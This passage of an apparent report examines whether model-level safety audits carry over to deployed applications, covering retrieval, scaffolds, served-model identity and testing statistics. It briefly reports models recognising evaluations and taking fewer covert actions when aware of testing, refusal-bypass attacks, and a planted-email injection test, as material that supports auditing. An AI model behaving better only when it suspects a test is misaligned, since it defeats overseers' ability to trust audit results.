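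|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B (V0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Llama-3-8B's overall rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% when it was given Wikipedia documents, and about four-fifths of its unsafe answers followed safe documents. It gave unsafe answers in 7 of 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them. An audit of the model alone could have correctly reported no failures in the other nine categories, but that finding would not have held once the model was given the documents.

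An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two ways harmless text can contribute to a harmful answer. A model may repurpose the information, as when it turned a document about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading a pursuit. It may also add harmful details from its own memory, even when told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that summarising sources differs from the situations in safety training, so the model treats the request as ordinary work and, once it starts to answer, uses whatever it knows.

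The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the task, because models given documents were also told to base their answers on them. A low rate of unsafe answers can also be misleading. Gemma-7B seemed unaffected by safe documents, but it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions, often because it wrongly concluded that the documents held no answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better example of safety carrying over, since its unsafe answers barely increased and it was the most accurate of the 11 models on harmless questions.

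Retrieved documents can also make an attack less effective. An and colleagues used two automated methods to find text that gets around a model's refusals, and most of the text that worked without documents failed with them. Attacks designed with the documents in place succeeded more often. The attack success rate an audit measures without documents could therefore be too high for an application with retrieval, even if its rate of unsafe answers to plain harmful questions is too low.

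Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, let five small models decide when to search Wikipedia or the web. On one harmfulness benchmark, Gemma3-4B refused 88% of requests without tools, 63% with Wikipedia and about 60% with web search. On a bias benchmark, LLaMA 3.2 with web search refused about 46% of requests, fewer than the 74% refused by a version of the same model whose refusal behaviour had been deliberately weakened.

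A lower refusal rate doesn't always mean more harm, because a model may find a harmless way to answer, but Yu and colleagues report that harmfulness and bias also worsened. They conclude that safety instructions in the prompt fail to solve the problem, although their refusal rates are more mixed. On the second harmfulness benchmark, such instructions raised the refusal rate of LLaMA with one web agent from 61% to 82%, the same as without retrieval. For Mistral with another web agent, the rate barely changed (57% and 55%).

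### Relevant, irrelevant and dangerous documents

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested which feature of the documents matters by using hand-picked documents instead of search results. It asked five open-weight models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a Wikipedia article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic that did not contain it, and with random harmless articles. The table shows how often each model gave the requested information correctly.

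| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Some correct answers were not harmful, so three classifiers judged harm separately. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two flagged it. By this measure too, every model gave unsafe answers most often when the documents contained the answer. With articles on the same topic, the rate of unsafe answers was about the same as without documents, or lower, for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, slightly higher for Phi, and clearly higher for Qwen. The effect that An and colleagues found with safe documents therefore appears in only some models.

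Random articles led to the fewest unsafe answers in all five models, so a longer input can't be the whole explanation. But a model may decline because the articles don't contain the answer, rather than because it is unwilling to help with harm, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that evaluators should separate the two. An assistant that seems safe because its search tool works badly could become less safe when the company improves the tool.

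*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) tested agents that fetch web pages. It paired 320 harmful behaviours with 1,405 web addresses and sorted the pages by their stance on the behaviour. Pages with a safety message raised harmful compliance by 25% on average compared with no retrieval. One possible reason is that a page warning about a fraud usually has to describe how the fraud works. A company therefore can't rule out the problem by checking that its documents are meant to prevent harm.

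The documents in the IT-support assistant's archive are probably closer to the articles that contained the answer than to random ones. A manual for administrators may explain how to switch off monitoring on a laptop, which is proper information for an administrator and harmful in the hands of an employee who is stealing data. The proportion of such documents matters a great deal. If Llama-3-8B's rates stayed at 7.9% with safe documents and 31.5% with unsafe ones, but 30% of harmful questions retrieved an unsafe set instead of 5.3%, its overall rate would be

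0.7 × 7.9% + 0.3 × 31.5% ≈ 15%

compared with 9.2% on Wikipedia and 0.3% with no documents.

Comparisons between models held up better than the rates did. An and colleagues' ranking was mostly the same with and without documents, apart from Gemma. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Phi was the safest model and Llama the second safest, with or without documents. But Qwen fell from third safest without documents to least safe when the documents contained the answer or covered the same topic.

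### Bias before and after further training

Researchers asked a similar question about bias before chat assistants became common. At that time, builders usually took a pretrained model and trained it further for one task, such as sorting biographies by occupation. Many hoped that measuring and reducing bias in the pretrained model would make the finished application less biased too. This idea became known as the bias transfer hypothesis.

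*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2021) compared bias in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with bias in systems built on them, and found no correlation that held reliably across tasks and languages. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues reduced bias in a pretrained language model before training it further. This did little to reduce discrimination in the finished classifiers. The data used for the further training predicted that discrimination better than the pretrained model's bias did.

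These experiments changed the weights and used different measures of bias before and after, so a poor correlation is less surprising than it would be for a chat model with a new system prompt. They remain relevant to builders who fine-tune. If the IT-support company fine-tuned its model on old tickets in which staff had answered some groups of employees more helpfully than others, an audit of the original model could not have detected that pattern.

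### Models that recognise a test

All these experiments compare one test with another. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. This does not show that models behave differently when they recognise a test, but Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found some evidence that they do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being tested.

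The measured rate is then an average over prompts that the model recognises as tests and prompts that it doesn't. Suppose the IT-support model recognised 80% of the auditors' harmful requests as tests and complied with 0.5% of those, but with 8% of the rest. The measured rate would be 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 2%, as the audit reported. If the model treats no requests in the company's product as tests, its rate on the same kinds of request there would be 8%. With 80% recognition, that rate could be as high as 2% / 0.2 = 10%, if the model refused every request it recognised as a test. If it recognised every prompt as a test, the audit would put no limit on its rate in the product.

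A count of zero is also weaker evidence if the model recognised the prompts as tests. If it recognised 90% of the 3,000 privacy prompts, only 300 would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The 95% upper limit on the disclosure rate would then rise from 0.1% to 1%. Adding more prompts of the same kind would lower that limit only if the model failed to recognise some of them.

A model can also do better in tests without recognising them. Gringras suggests that developers may train models to behave safely in the format benchmarks use, a direct question in a standard layout. A scaffold that changes the format would then also weaken the behaviour. Gringras had no access to the training data, so this is a hypothesis. Both explanations predict that a model will do worse in a product than in a test, but they call for different remedies. Testing in the product's format would address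 a dependence on format, but a model that recognises tests might recognise that one too.

### When rates have carried over

Some changes to the configuration made little difference. In Gringras's study, four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark were equivalent to direct access within 2 points: ReAct on BBQ, TruthfulQA and sycophancy, and the critic on the refusal test. On a control test of facts about AI, no scaffold significantly lowered any model's score. In a smaller experiment on 200 questions, asking five models to reason at length before answering changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

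A scaffold with several workers can leave scores almost unchanged if each worker sees the whole question. Gringras had three workers answer every question in full and a fourth call combine their answers. On multiple-choice questions, 772 of 1,100 answers were safe or correct, the same number as with direct access. With free answers, the totals were 837 and 843. In a small test with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's own version of map-reduce lost 28 points. The version in LangChain, a widely used software framework, lost only 4, and its workers also see the original question.

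None of these cases involved outside documents. In most of them the model received the whole question and no new instruction to look for a particular fault, except that the critic had such an instruction and map-reduce split the question on the control test. Each comparison used the same questions and scoring. If a builder's scaffold also keeps the question whole and adds neither documents nor such an instruction, there is some reason to expect an average rate to stay within a few points of the audit's figure. The expectation is weaker for any one model, because DeepSeek's resistance to sycophancy rose by 6.8 points with ReAct even though the average over all models barely moved.

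A change of a few percentage points may also be too large when the original rate is low. A margin of 2 points is small compared with Gringras's average of 75.9% safe answers, but the IT-support model complied with only 2% of harmful requests, so a change within that margin could eliminate its compliance or double it to 4%. Because the assistant adds internal documents to most requests, it also doesn't meet the conditions under which Gringras found such small changes.

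## How can an application auditor check which findings to reuse?

An application auditor rarely has the time or access to repeat a whole model-level audit, so she has to decide which of its findings she can rely on. All of them assume that the application calls the same model the earlier auditors tested, an assumption that is hard to check.

### Whether the served model is the audited one

Most builders don't have the model's weights. Their software sends text and a model name to a provider, which returns an answer. The name may refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version, or to an alias, which the provider can switch to a newer version without the builder changing anything. Even with a snapshot, the provider can add a filter or a hidden system prompt, or run the model at lower numerical precision to cut costs.

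*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. It checked whether the documentation identified the tested version, gave an identifier for the served version that customers can see, and explained which changes in behaviour lead the provider to retest or to narrow its safety claims. No provider documented all three. In four small tests of live services, behaviour varied with the language, the serving context, the type of response and the date, but there was too little public information to determine why.

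*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine providers in more detail. Seven published quantitative safety results, but only Anthropic named the tested snapshot in a form that customers can call. Even then, some of Anthropic's dangerous-capability results were the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. No provider gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the safety report. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but no public information connects these to the snapshot dated August 7, 2025 that customers can call.

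Aliases make the problem worse. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while changing the model behind it through ten documented releases. The host matters too, because Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Only one of the seven hosts in the study, Together AI, disclosed the numerical precision of each model.

Both studies cover only what providers make public. A provider may keep complete internal records and show them to a large customer under contract. The scores in *Silent Updates* also come from a single rater, although a co-author checked the evidence behind them. But the gap is technically avoidable. Replicate, another host, labels each deployment with a hash, a short code computed from its contents. An auditor who records the hash can later confirm that the served files are identical to the ones she tested.

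Without such a code, a builder could try to recognise the model from its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a NeurIPS paper, found that statistical tests on a model's text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions. *AgentProv* (2026) adds that a provider's system prompt can distort the text enough for such tests to indicate a swap when the provider has not made one. Six of the nine providers also restrict benchmarking or competitive use in terms that could discourage independent tests, so a builder should read the contract first. A pinned snapshot and a written statement from the provider are usually the best evidence a builder can get.

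Sometimes builders cannot use the version of the model that was audited. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) examined the small language model that Apple builds into its devices. Apple's published results concern a private adapter, a set of extra weights that specialises the model for tasks such as summarising. Outside developers can use only the general base model. When asked 110 questions that rested on a false premise, this base model confidently invented an answer 69% of the time. It also refused to summarise 18% of 310 harmless texts, and Apple's more permissive setting made no difference.

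Apple's own figures may be accurate for the adapter, but they don't describe anything an outside developer can ship. The study has a smaller version of the same problem. It did not record the exact build of the model or the operating system, so after an update nobody can tell whether its rates still apply.

### Conditions of use in safety engineering

Carmakers have long bought parts from suppliers who don't know which vehicle the parts will go into. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes certain conditions of use, then develops and tests the part under them. It lists those conditions in a safety manual, which ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* defines as setting out the constraints and activities required for integrating the part. The carmaker then has to check every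 condition. Chip supplier Microchip's safety document *Abbreviations and Definitions* requires the integrator to verify and fulfil all the assumptions of use.

Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, worked through a real case. They wrote each condition as half of a contract, in which the part guarantees some behaviour if its surroundings meet an assumption. Their part was software that moves the arm of a wheel loader, a heavy construction vehicle, to a stored position. One contract reads roughly as follows:

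- **Assumption:** the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, the hydraulics deviate by at most 0.01, and the stored position adds no error.
- **Guarantee:** the arm stops within 0.04 radians of the stored position.

The engineers reused the software in two loaders. The small loader often works in public places on tasks that need precision, so they fitted a better sensor and protected the stored position with an error-detecting code. With these changes the assumption held, so they could reuse the guarantee and the test results behind it. The giant loader did not meet the assumption about the hydraulics, so they could not reuse the guarantee for it. This was acceptable because that loader works on closed sites, where an imprecise stop reduces quality but is not a hazard.

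A second contract covers a timer that stops the arm if a movement takes too long, which may mean that hydraulic fluid is leaking. The timer must be set to between 1 and 1.2 times the duration of a full lift. That is 10 to 12 seconds for the giant and about 5 to 6 seconds for the small loader, whose arm rises twice as fast. The two machines belong to one product line and run identical software, but copying the giant's setting to the small loader would let a leak continue for about twice as long as intended.

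Šljivo and colleagues also distinguish strong contracts, which must hold wherever the part is used, from weak ones, which may hold in only some systems. In an AI audit, the right model version is a strong condition because every finding depends on it. The absence of a script tool is a weak condition that matters only for some findings.

The comparison with vehicle parts has limits. Engineers can measure a sensor's accuracy, but they have no instrument for measuring whether employees' requests resemble an auditor's. Changes are also harder to contain. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), engineers cannot trace the effects of retraining in fine detail, so they must validate the whole machine-learning system again. The car standard doesn't supply a finished method either. Šljivo and colleagues point out that it calls for assumptions to be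 stated and validated but doesn't explain how, and ISO (2018) describes its volume of guidelines as purely informative.

Manufacturers of medical software must also follow special procedures for third-party components. *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (2021) proposed applying these procedures to machine-learning models and listed the data that a model's developer should give the manufacturer.

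### An audit finding with its conditions attached

An audit report could include the same kind of contract. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* lists the minimum content of a robustness claim: what the auditor assessed, which behaviour counts as acceptable, and under what conditions. Most of the 128 practitioners who reviewed the proposed requirements supported them, and their comments led to another requirement about components that outside companies control. Nobody has yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits.

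The findings about the IT-support model look less reusable once the auditors add their conditions.

| Finding | Conditions in the audit | Does the assistant meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed every long network-intrusion task | Command line, one attempt per task, no information about the target | No: it can read network documents and retry scripts |
| 92% on certification questions | All necessary facts in the question, no retrieved documents | Only when an employee describes the fault completely |
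| Complied with 2% of harmful requests | Chat only, no tools or documents, mostly open requests for harm | No |
| Disclosed personal data in 0 of 3,000 prompts | No personal records in the input | No: it retrieves employees' files |

Writing these conditions down costs the auditors almost nothing, because they already know them. The builder would otherwise have to guess them.

### What European rules give a builder

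The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to inform the companies that build on them. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the wording as of July 27, 2026, after the latest amendments, providers must keep two sets of documents. The set for authorities, who can request it, must include the results of the model's evaluation. The set for builders must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

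The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum content of the documents for builders. It includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, size and architecture, the formats it accepts, the tools needed to integrate it, and information about the training and testing data. Evaluation results are not on the list. A builder could argue that a good understanding of a model's limitations requires seeing some results, but the annex does not specify which ones or require the configuration behind them. The provider may also protect trade secrets. Providers of openly released models are exempt from both sets of documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

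The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) sets out more detailed expectations, and providers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter applies to models and not to the systems built on them, though it adopts a principle of assessing risks in context. Enforcement starts on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

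Two of its provisions bear on reuse. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 as requiring signatories to bring out a model's abilities in a way that matches both what misusers could do and the context in which the provider expects the model to be used, with scaffolding and tools among the examples. If providers follow this provision, the capability limits they find should hold for more applications than limits found through a bare chat interface. But the provider decides what use to expect, and may not have considered an assistant that holds a map of its owner's network.

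The other provision lets a provider reuse evidence from one model for another. Signatories must normally have independent outsiders evaluate a model, unless they have already shown that it is similarly safe to another model or cannot find suitable evaluators, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A model counts as "similarly safe" based on comparable benchmark scores and similar characteristics, such as architecture, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The provider of a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" can also be exempt from publishing certain summaries.

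This exemption is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests on nearly identical models, but it gives a builder little to rely on. Models with similar scores on standard tests can still behave differently as agents, as Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 did. A builder who learns that a provider has used the exemption should ask which tests supported it and whether any involved tools.

The rules on modification leave a larger gap. A builder who changes a model substantially can become responsible for it as a provider. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the Commission's guidelines offer an indicative threshold based on the computation used, which mainly concerns fine-tuning and leaves out many changes made around the model. By that measure, the IT-support company has not modified its model, because adding documents and a script tool requires no training. Yet these additions invalidate more of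 the audit than light fine-tuning might. The threshold allocates legal duties, and a builder cannot use it to determine whether an audit finding still holds.

### Singapore's guidance on testing applications

Singapore has put more emphasis on the finished application. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority has published a *Starter Kit* for testing applications built on language models, and a Global AI Assurance Pilot and Sandbox have applied similar principles to real products. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, published on July 8, 2026, adapts the kit's process and cites the pilot for practical cases. This guidance is not legally binding.

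The institute recommends that evaluators access the application the way its users do, with the same filters, memory and tools, but in an environment isolated from live systems. The test prompts should reflect the product's purpose. For software that writes medical notes, evaluators should use summaries of real consultations instead of multiple-choice questions. For an agent, they should score the steps as well as the result, and check that the agent's account of its actions is accurate.

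Deciding what counts as a pass is hard because no universal standard exists for such varied products. The institute suggests treating some failures as unacceptable however rarely they occur, so that a single case requires a fix and a new test. For other failures, evaluators can compare the application with its previous version, with people who do the same work, or with similar products. The institute acknowledges that results from different applications are difficult to compare and shared reporting standards do not yet exist.

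Its guidance is mainly about how to run a new test, and less about which tests a builder can skip because a model-level auditor has already done them.

### A procedure for reuse

An application auditor can combine the identity check, the stated conditions and the differences between kinds of claim into one procedure.

1. **Confirm identity.** Find out which version the auditors tested, and make the application call that version by its snapshot name. Ask the provider and the host about precision, filters and hidden prompts.
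2. **List what the application adds.** Include information, means of action, extra attempts, text from third parties, other models and changed weights, along with prompts and filters.
3. **Match each finding to its claim type.** A finding that a model can do something needs different conditions from a limit, a rate, a comparison or a count of zero.
4. **Reuse, retest or drop.** Reuse the finding if the application meets its conditions. Retest if it doesn't and the claim matters. Drop the finding if nobody needs the claim, or if a control outside the model can do the job better.
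5. **Repeat after changes.** Keep the list from step 2, so that a new tool or document collection leads back to the findings that it affects.

An application auditor should first check whether the application uses the same model version that was audited, because the other checks depend on it. If the auditor can't establish which version the provider serves, they should treat every finding as a finding about a similar model. Such findings may suggest what to test, but they can't replace the tests.

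In step 4, dropping a finding is often the cheapest option, as it was for the giant loader. Builders may resist because the finding looks reassuring and they have already paid for the model. But a limit on disclosures doesn't protect the company if it excludes the retrieved files, and quoting it could discourage staff from checking those files.

For step 5, Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger, designed for providers but also suitable for builders. A marked change in capability or refusals would require a full new evaluation. A drift in behaviour on a fixed set of prompts would require updated documents. Any change to a prompt, filter, tool or retrieval system would require an entry in a public log. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations. They also warn that a provider could tune its model to the fixed prompts, so at least some should stay secret or rotate.

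### How many prompts an equivalence test needs

Before reusing a rate, an auditor may want to show that the application has not changed it much. Finding no significant difference in a small comparison does not show this, though people often assume it does. Suppose the bare model fails on 10 of 200 prompts and the application on 16 of 200. The difference between 5% and 8% is not statistically significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +7 percentage points, so the application's failure rate could be more than double the model's.

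Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test presumes that the rates differ by enough to matter until the data show otherwise. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest change that would not matter. She concludes that the rates are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a rise as large as the margin and one against an equally large fall.

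Let p be the failure rate in both configurations and d the margin. If there is truly no difference, the number of prompts that each configuration needs for an 80% chance of passing is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level. The 1.282 comes from the 80% power, because the remaining 20% chance of failing the test is split between differences that happen to come out too high and too low. For a rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points,

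n = 8.57 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 2,035

The auditor therefore needs about 2,000 prompts per configuration, or 4,000 runs in total. With that many, the confidence interval extends about 1.1 points on each side of the observed difference, so the test passes if the two observed rates differ by less than about 0.9 points.

The required number of prompts depends heavily on the assumptions. If the application's true rate is 6% instead of 5%, the change is still within the margin, but the auditor needs about 6,400 prompts per configuration for an 80% chance of showing this. If the rate is 5% but the margin is halved to 1 point, the original number quadruples to more than 8,000.

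Running the same prompts through both configurations can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. That number then depends on how often the two results disagree. Suppose 2% of prompts fail only in the bare model and another 2% fail only in the application. The total disagreement rate, 0.04, replaces the term 2p(1 − p), which is 0.095, and about 860 prompts are enough. Pairing would not help if the two configurations failed on entirely different prompts.

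The auditor should choose the margin based on how the result will be used, since no formula supplies it. Pandey and colleagues used an equivalence test to show that users could not tell the Apple model's confident errors from its correct answers. They set the margin at the weakest discrimination that would still make a filter marginally useful, and explained that choice. A margin of 2 points may be reasonable for a 5% rate of clumsy answers, but it is too wide for the IT-support model's 2% compliance rate. Testing that compliance rate with a 1-point margin would take about 3,400 prompts per configuration, or 2,400 if the company wanted to rule out only an increase.

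If the company only wants to know the failure rate of its finished application, it doesn't need an equivalence test. About 1,800 runs of the application alone would estimate a 5% rate to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence. An equivalence test, which compares the application with the bare model, is worth paying for when it will support later decisions, such as whether a harmless-looking change to the scaffold can go ahead without a new test.

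### The IT-support assistant, step by step

Suppose the company now applies the procedure. The results below are invented, like the company.

The company needs to confirm that its assistant uses the model that was audited. The audit covers a snapshot from March, but the assistant has been calling an alias, so the company switches it to the March snapshot. The provider confirms in writing that the weights are the ones the auditors tested. However, the cloud host applies its own content filter and won't disclose the numerical precision at which it runs the model. As a rough check, the company gives the bare model 300 certification questions. It answers 273 correctly, or 91%, with a margin of error of about 3 points, which is consistent with the audit's 92%. This result makes it unlikely that the host is running a much weaker model, but it can't rule out a slightly compressed copy.

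**Additions.** The assistant has a system prompt and filters. It also has four of the six additions that can let an application do more than its model: internal documents, tools, repeated attempts at a script, and a ticket archive that contains text from outsiders. The company has not fine-tuned the model, and no second model writes the scripts.

The intrusion result does not carry over. The company replaces the open script tool with 12 approved scripts and removes the network diagrams from the search index, instead of building a copy of its network for a new test. Its engineers confirm that none of the 12 scripts can open a connection to another machine. This gives a firmer limit on what the assistant itself can do than the audit did, whatever the model attempts. An employee could still ask the assistant for commands and run them by hand. The company has no evidence about how much the assistant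 would help her, so it makes no claim about this and keeps its existing network monitoring.

The company reuses the 92% certification score only to help staff interpret failed tickets. It runs a randomised trial with its help desk to find out how many faults employees will get fixed.

The 2% compliance rate was measured in chat, so the company retests it with the assistant connected to dummy accounts. It sends 1,000 harmful requests, many of which look like routine work. The model attempts an unsafe call in 60 of them (6%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 7.5%). The permission checks block 45 of these calls, and the other 15 (1.5% of requests) take effect. The assistant makes the right call in 470 of 500 legitimate requests, so it isn't passing the safety test by avoiding its tools. Staff read all 15 completed cases and find that 11 were resets of a colleague's account. Sending a code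 to the account's owner would have stopped these, so the company adds that rule and repeats the test.

The company also scores the written replies to the same requests, because its documents could make harmful explanations more likely. It runs a separate set of tests in which the employee's request is innocent and a planted e-mail from a supplier contains the harmful instruction. The audit had no result to reuse for that case.

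The company does not reuse the disclosure count. It changes the search tool to return only documents the logged-in employee may open, and tests this restriction directly. It then plants invented personal records in restricted folders and runs 1,500 conversations in which employees without access try to get them. None succeeds. If the conversations are independent and typical of real attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.2%.

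The company has reused only one of the four findings, and in a reduced form. But it also learned from the report where to look, and two of the replacements are permission checks that will stay valid when the model changes.

**Changes.** Six months later, the provider announces that it will retire the March snapshot. *RADE* (2026), a framework for operating language-model applications safely, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of earlier requests and on new ones. It also measures drift as the share of requests for which two versions produce different types of outcome, such as an answer, an abstention, a referral to a person or the authorisation of an action.

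The company has saved 500 requests. The new version chooses a different outcome for 40 of them, a drift of 8%. Some of this is chance, since the old version's outcomes also differed on 5% of requests when the company ran it twice. Staff read all 40 and find seven that the old version refused and the new one answers with a tool call. *RADE* points out that drift is not itself a failure and may be an improvement, and that the measure misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. The company therefore also scores the answers for correctness.

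Because the weights have changed, the company must get the audit report on the new version and repeat the steps. The tests of the script list, the owner's code and the search permissions still hold. The company should make its comparison before the retirement date, while it can still run the old version.

Users can change even without an update. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that auditors should continuously monitor deployed systems and estimate the risk that these systems violate a stated requirement. This is difficult when nobody knows the right answer to each request, or when people disagree about what the requirement means. The company can start more simply, by tracking the share of each kind of request in its logs, recalculating its failure rate when the mix changes, and retesting if the new rate is too high.

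### The cost of testing every configuration

Builders may object that they can't afford all this testing. Three models, four system prompts, four sets of tools, and retrieval on or off make 96 configurations. Measuring a single rate in all of them, with 2,035 prompts each, would take about 195,000 runs. Scoring often costs more than running the model. If an expert needs two minutes to score each answer, comparing just two configurations takes more than 130 hours. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* also lists cost among the main difficulties of auditing, since limited testing weakens the conclusions an auditor can draw.

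The objection is right about exhaustive testing, but most companies don't need to test exhaustively. The IT-support company will release one configuration, and it needs new evidence only for the claims that the configuration undermines. It avoided a costly intrusion test by restricting a tool. It can run paired prompts, use software to check which tool calls occurred, and have experts review only the replies that need judgement. The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests that evaluators with few resources start with a small, focused sample to find obvious problems before they pay for a large one. A sample of 50 requests can quickly reveal that a rate has become unacceptable, although it won't establish that the rate is unchanged.

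A platform whose customers write their own instructions is harder to check because it may serve thousands of configurations, but it can test a random sample of them. If 59 randomly chosen configurations all meet a requirement, the platform can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all its configurations violate it, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. This assumes that each test reliably detects a violation. The result also doesn't identify which configurations violate the requirement, so the platform should separately examine those with powerful tools or sensitive documents.

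Model providers could do some of the testing. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) maps evaluations to organisations along the supply chain, from the producer of a model to the company that deploys a product. A provider that tested its model in several common scaffolds, with and without retrieval, and published the test conditions would spare thousands of builders the same work. Hardy and colleagues' results on agents suggest that this would improve the evidence more than testing more prompts in a single scaffold. Each builder would still have to test whatever is specific to its own product.

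The objection still mostly holds for rare and severe harms. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 requests, a company would need to run about 300,000 independent trials with no failures, and repeat them after each change to the system. Few companies can pay for that. The rest can remove the tool or documents that make the harm possible, put a check outside the model, or avoid claiming that the failure is that rare.
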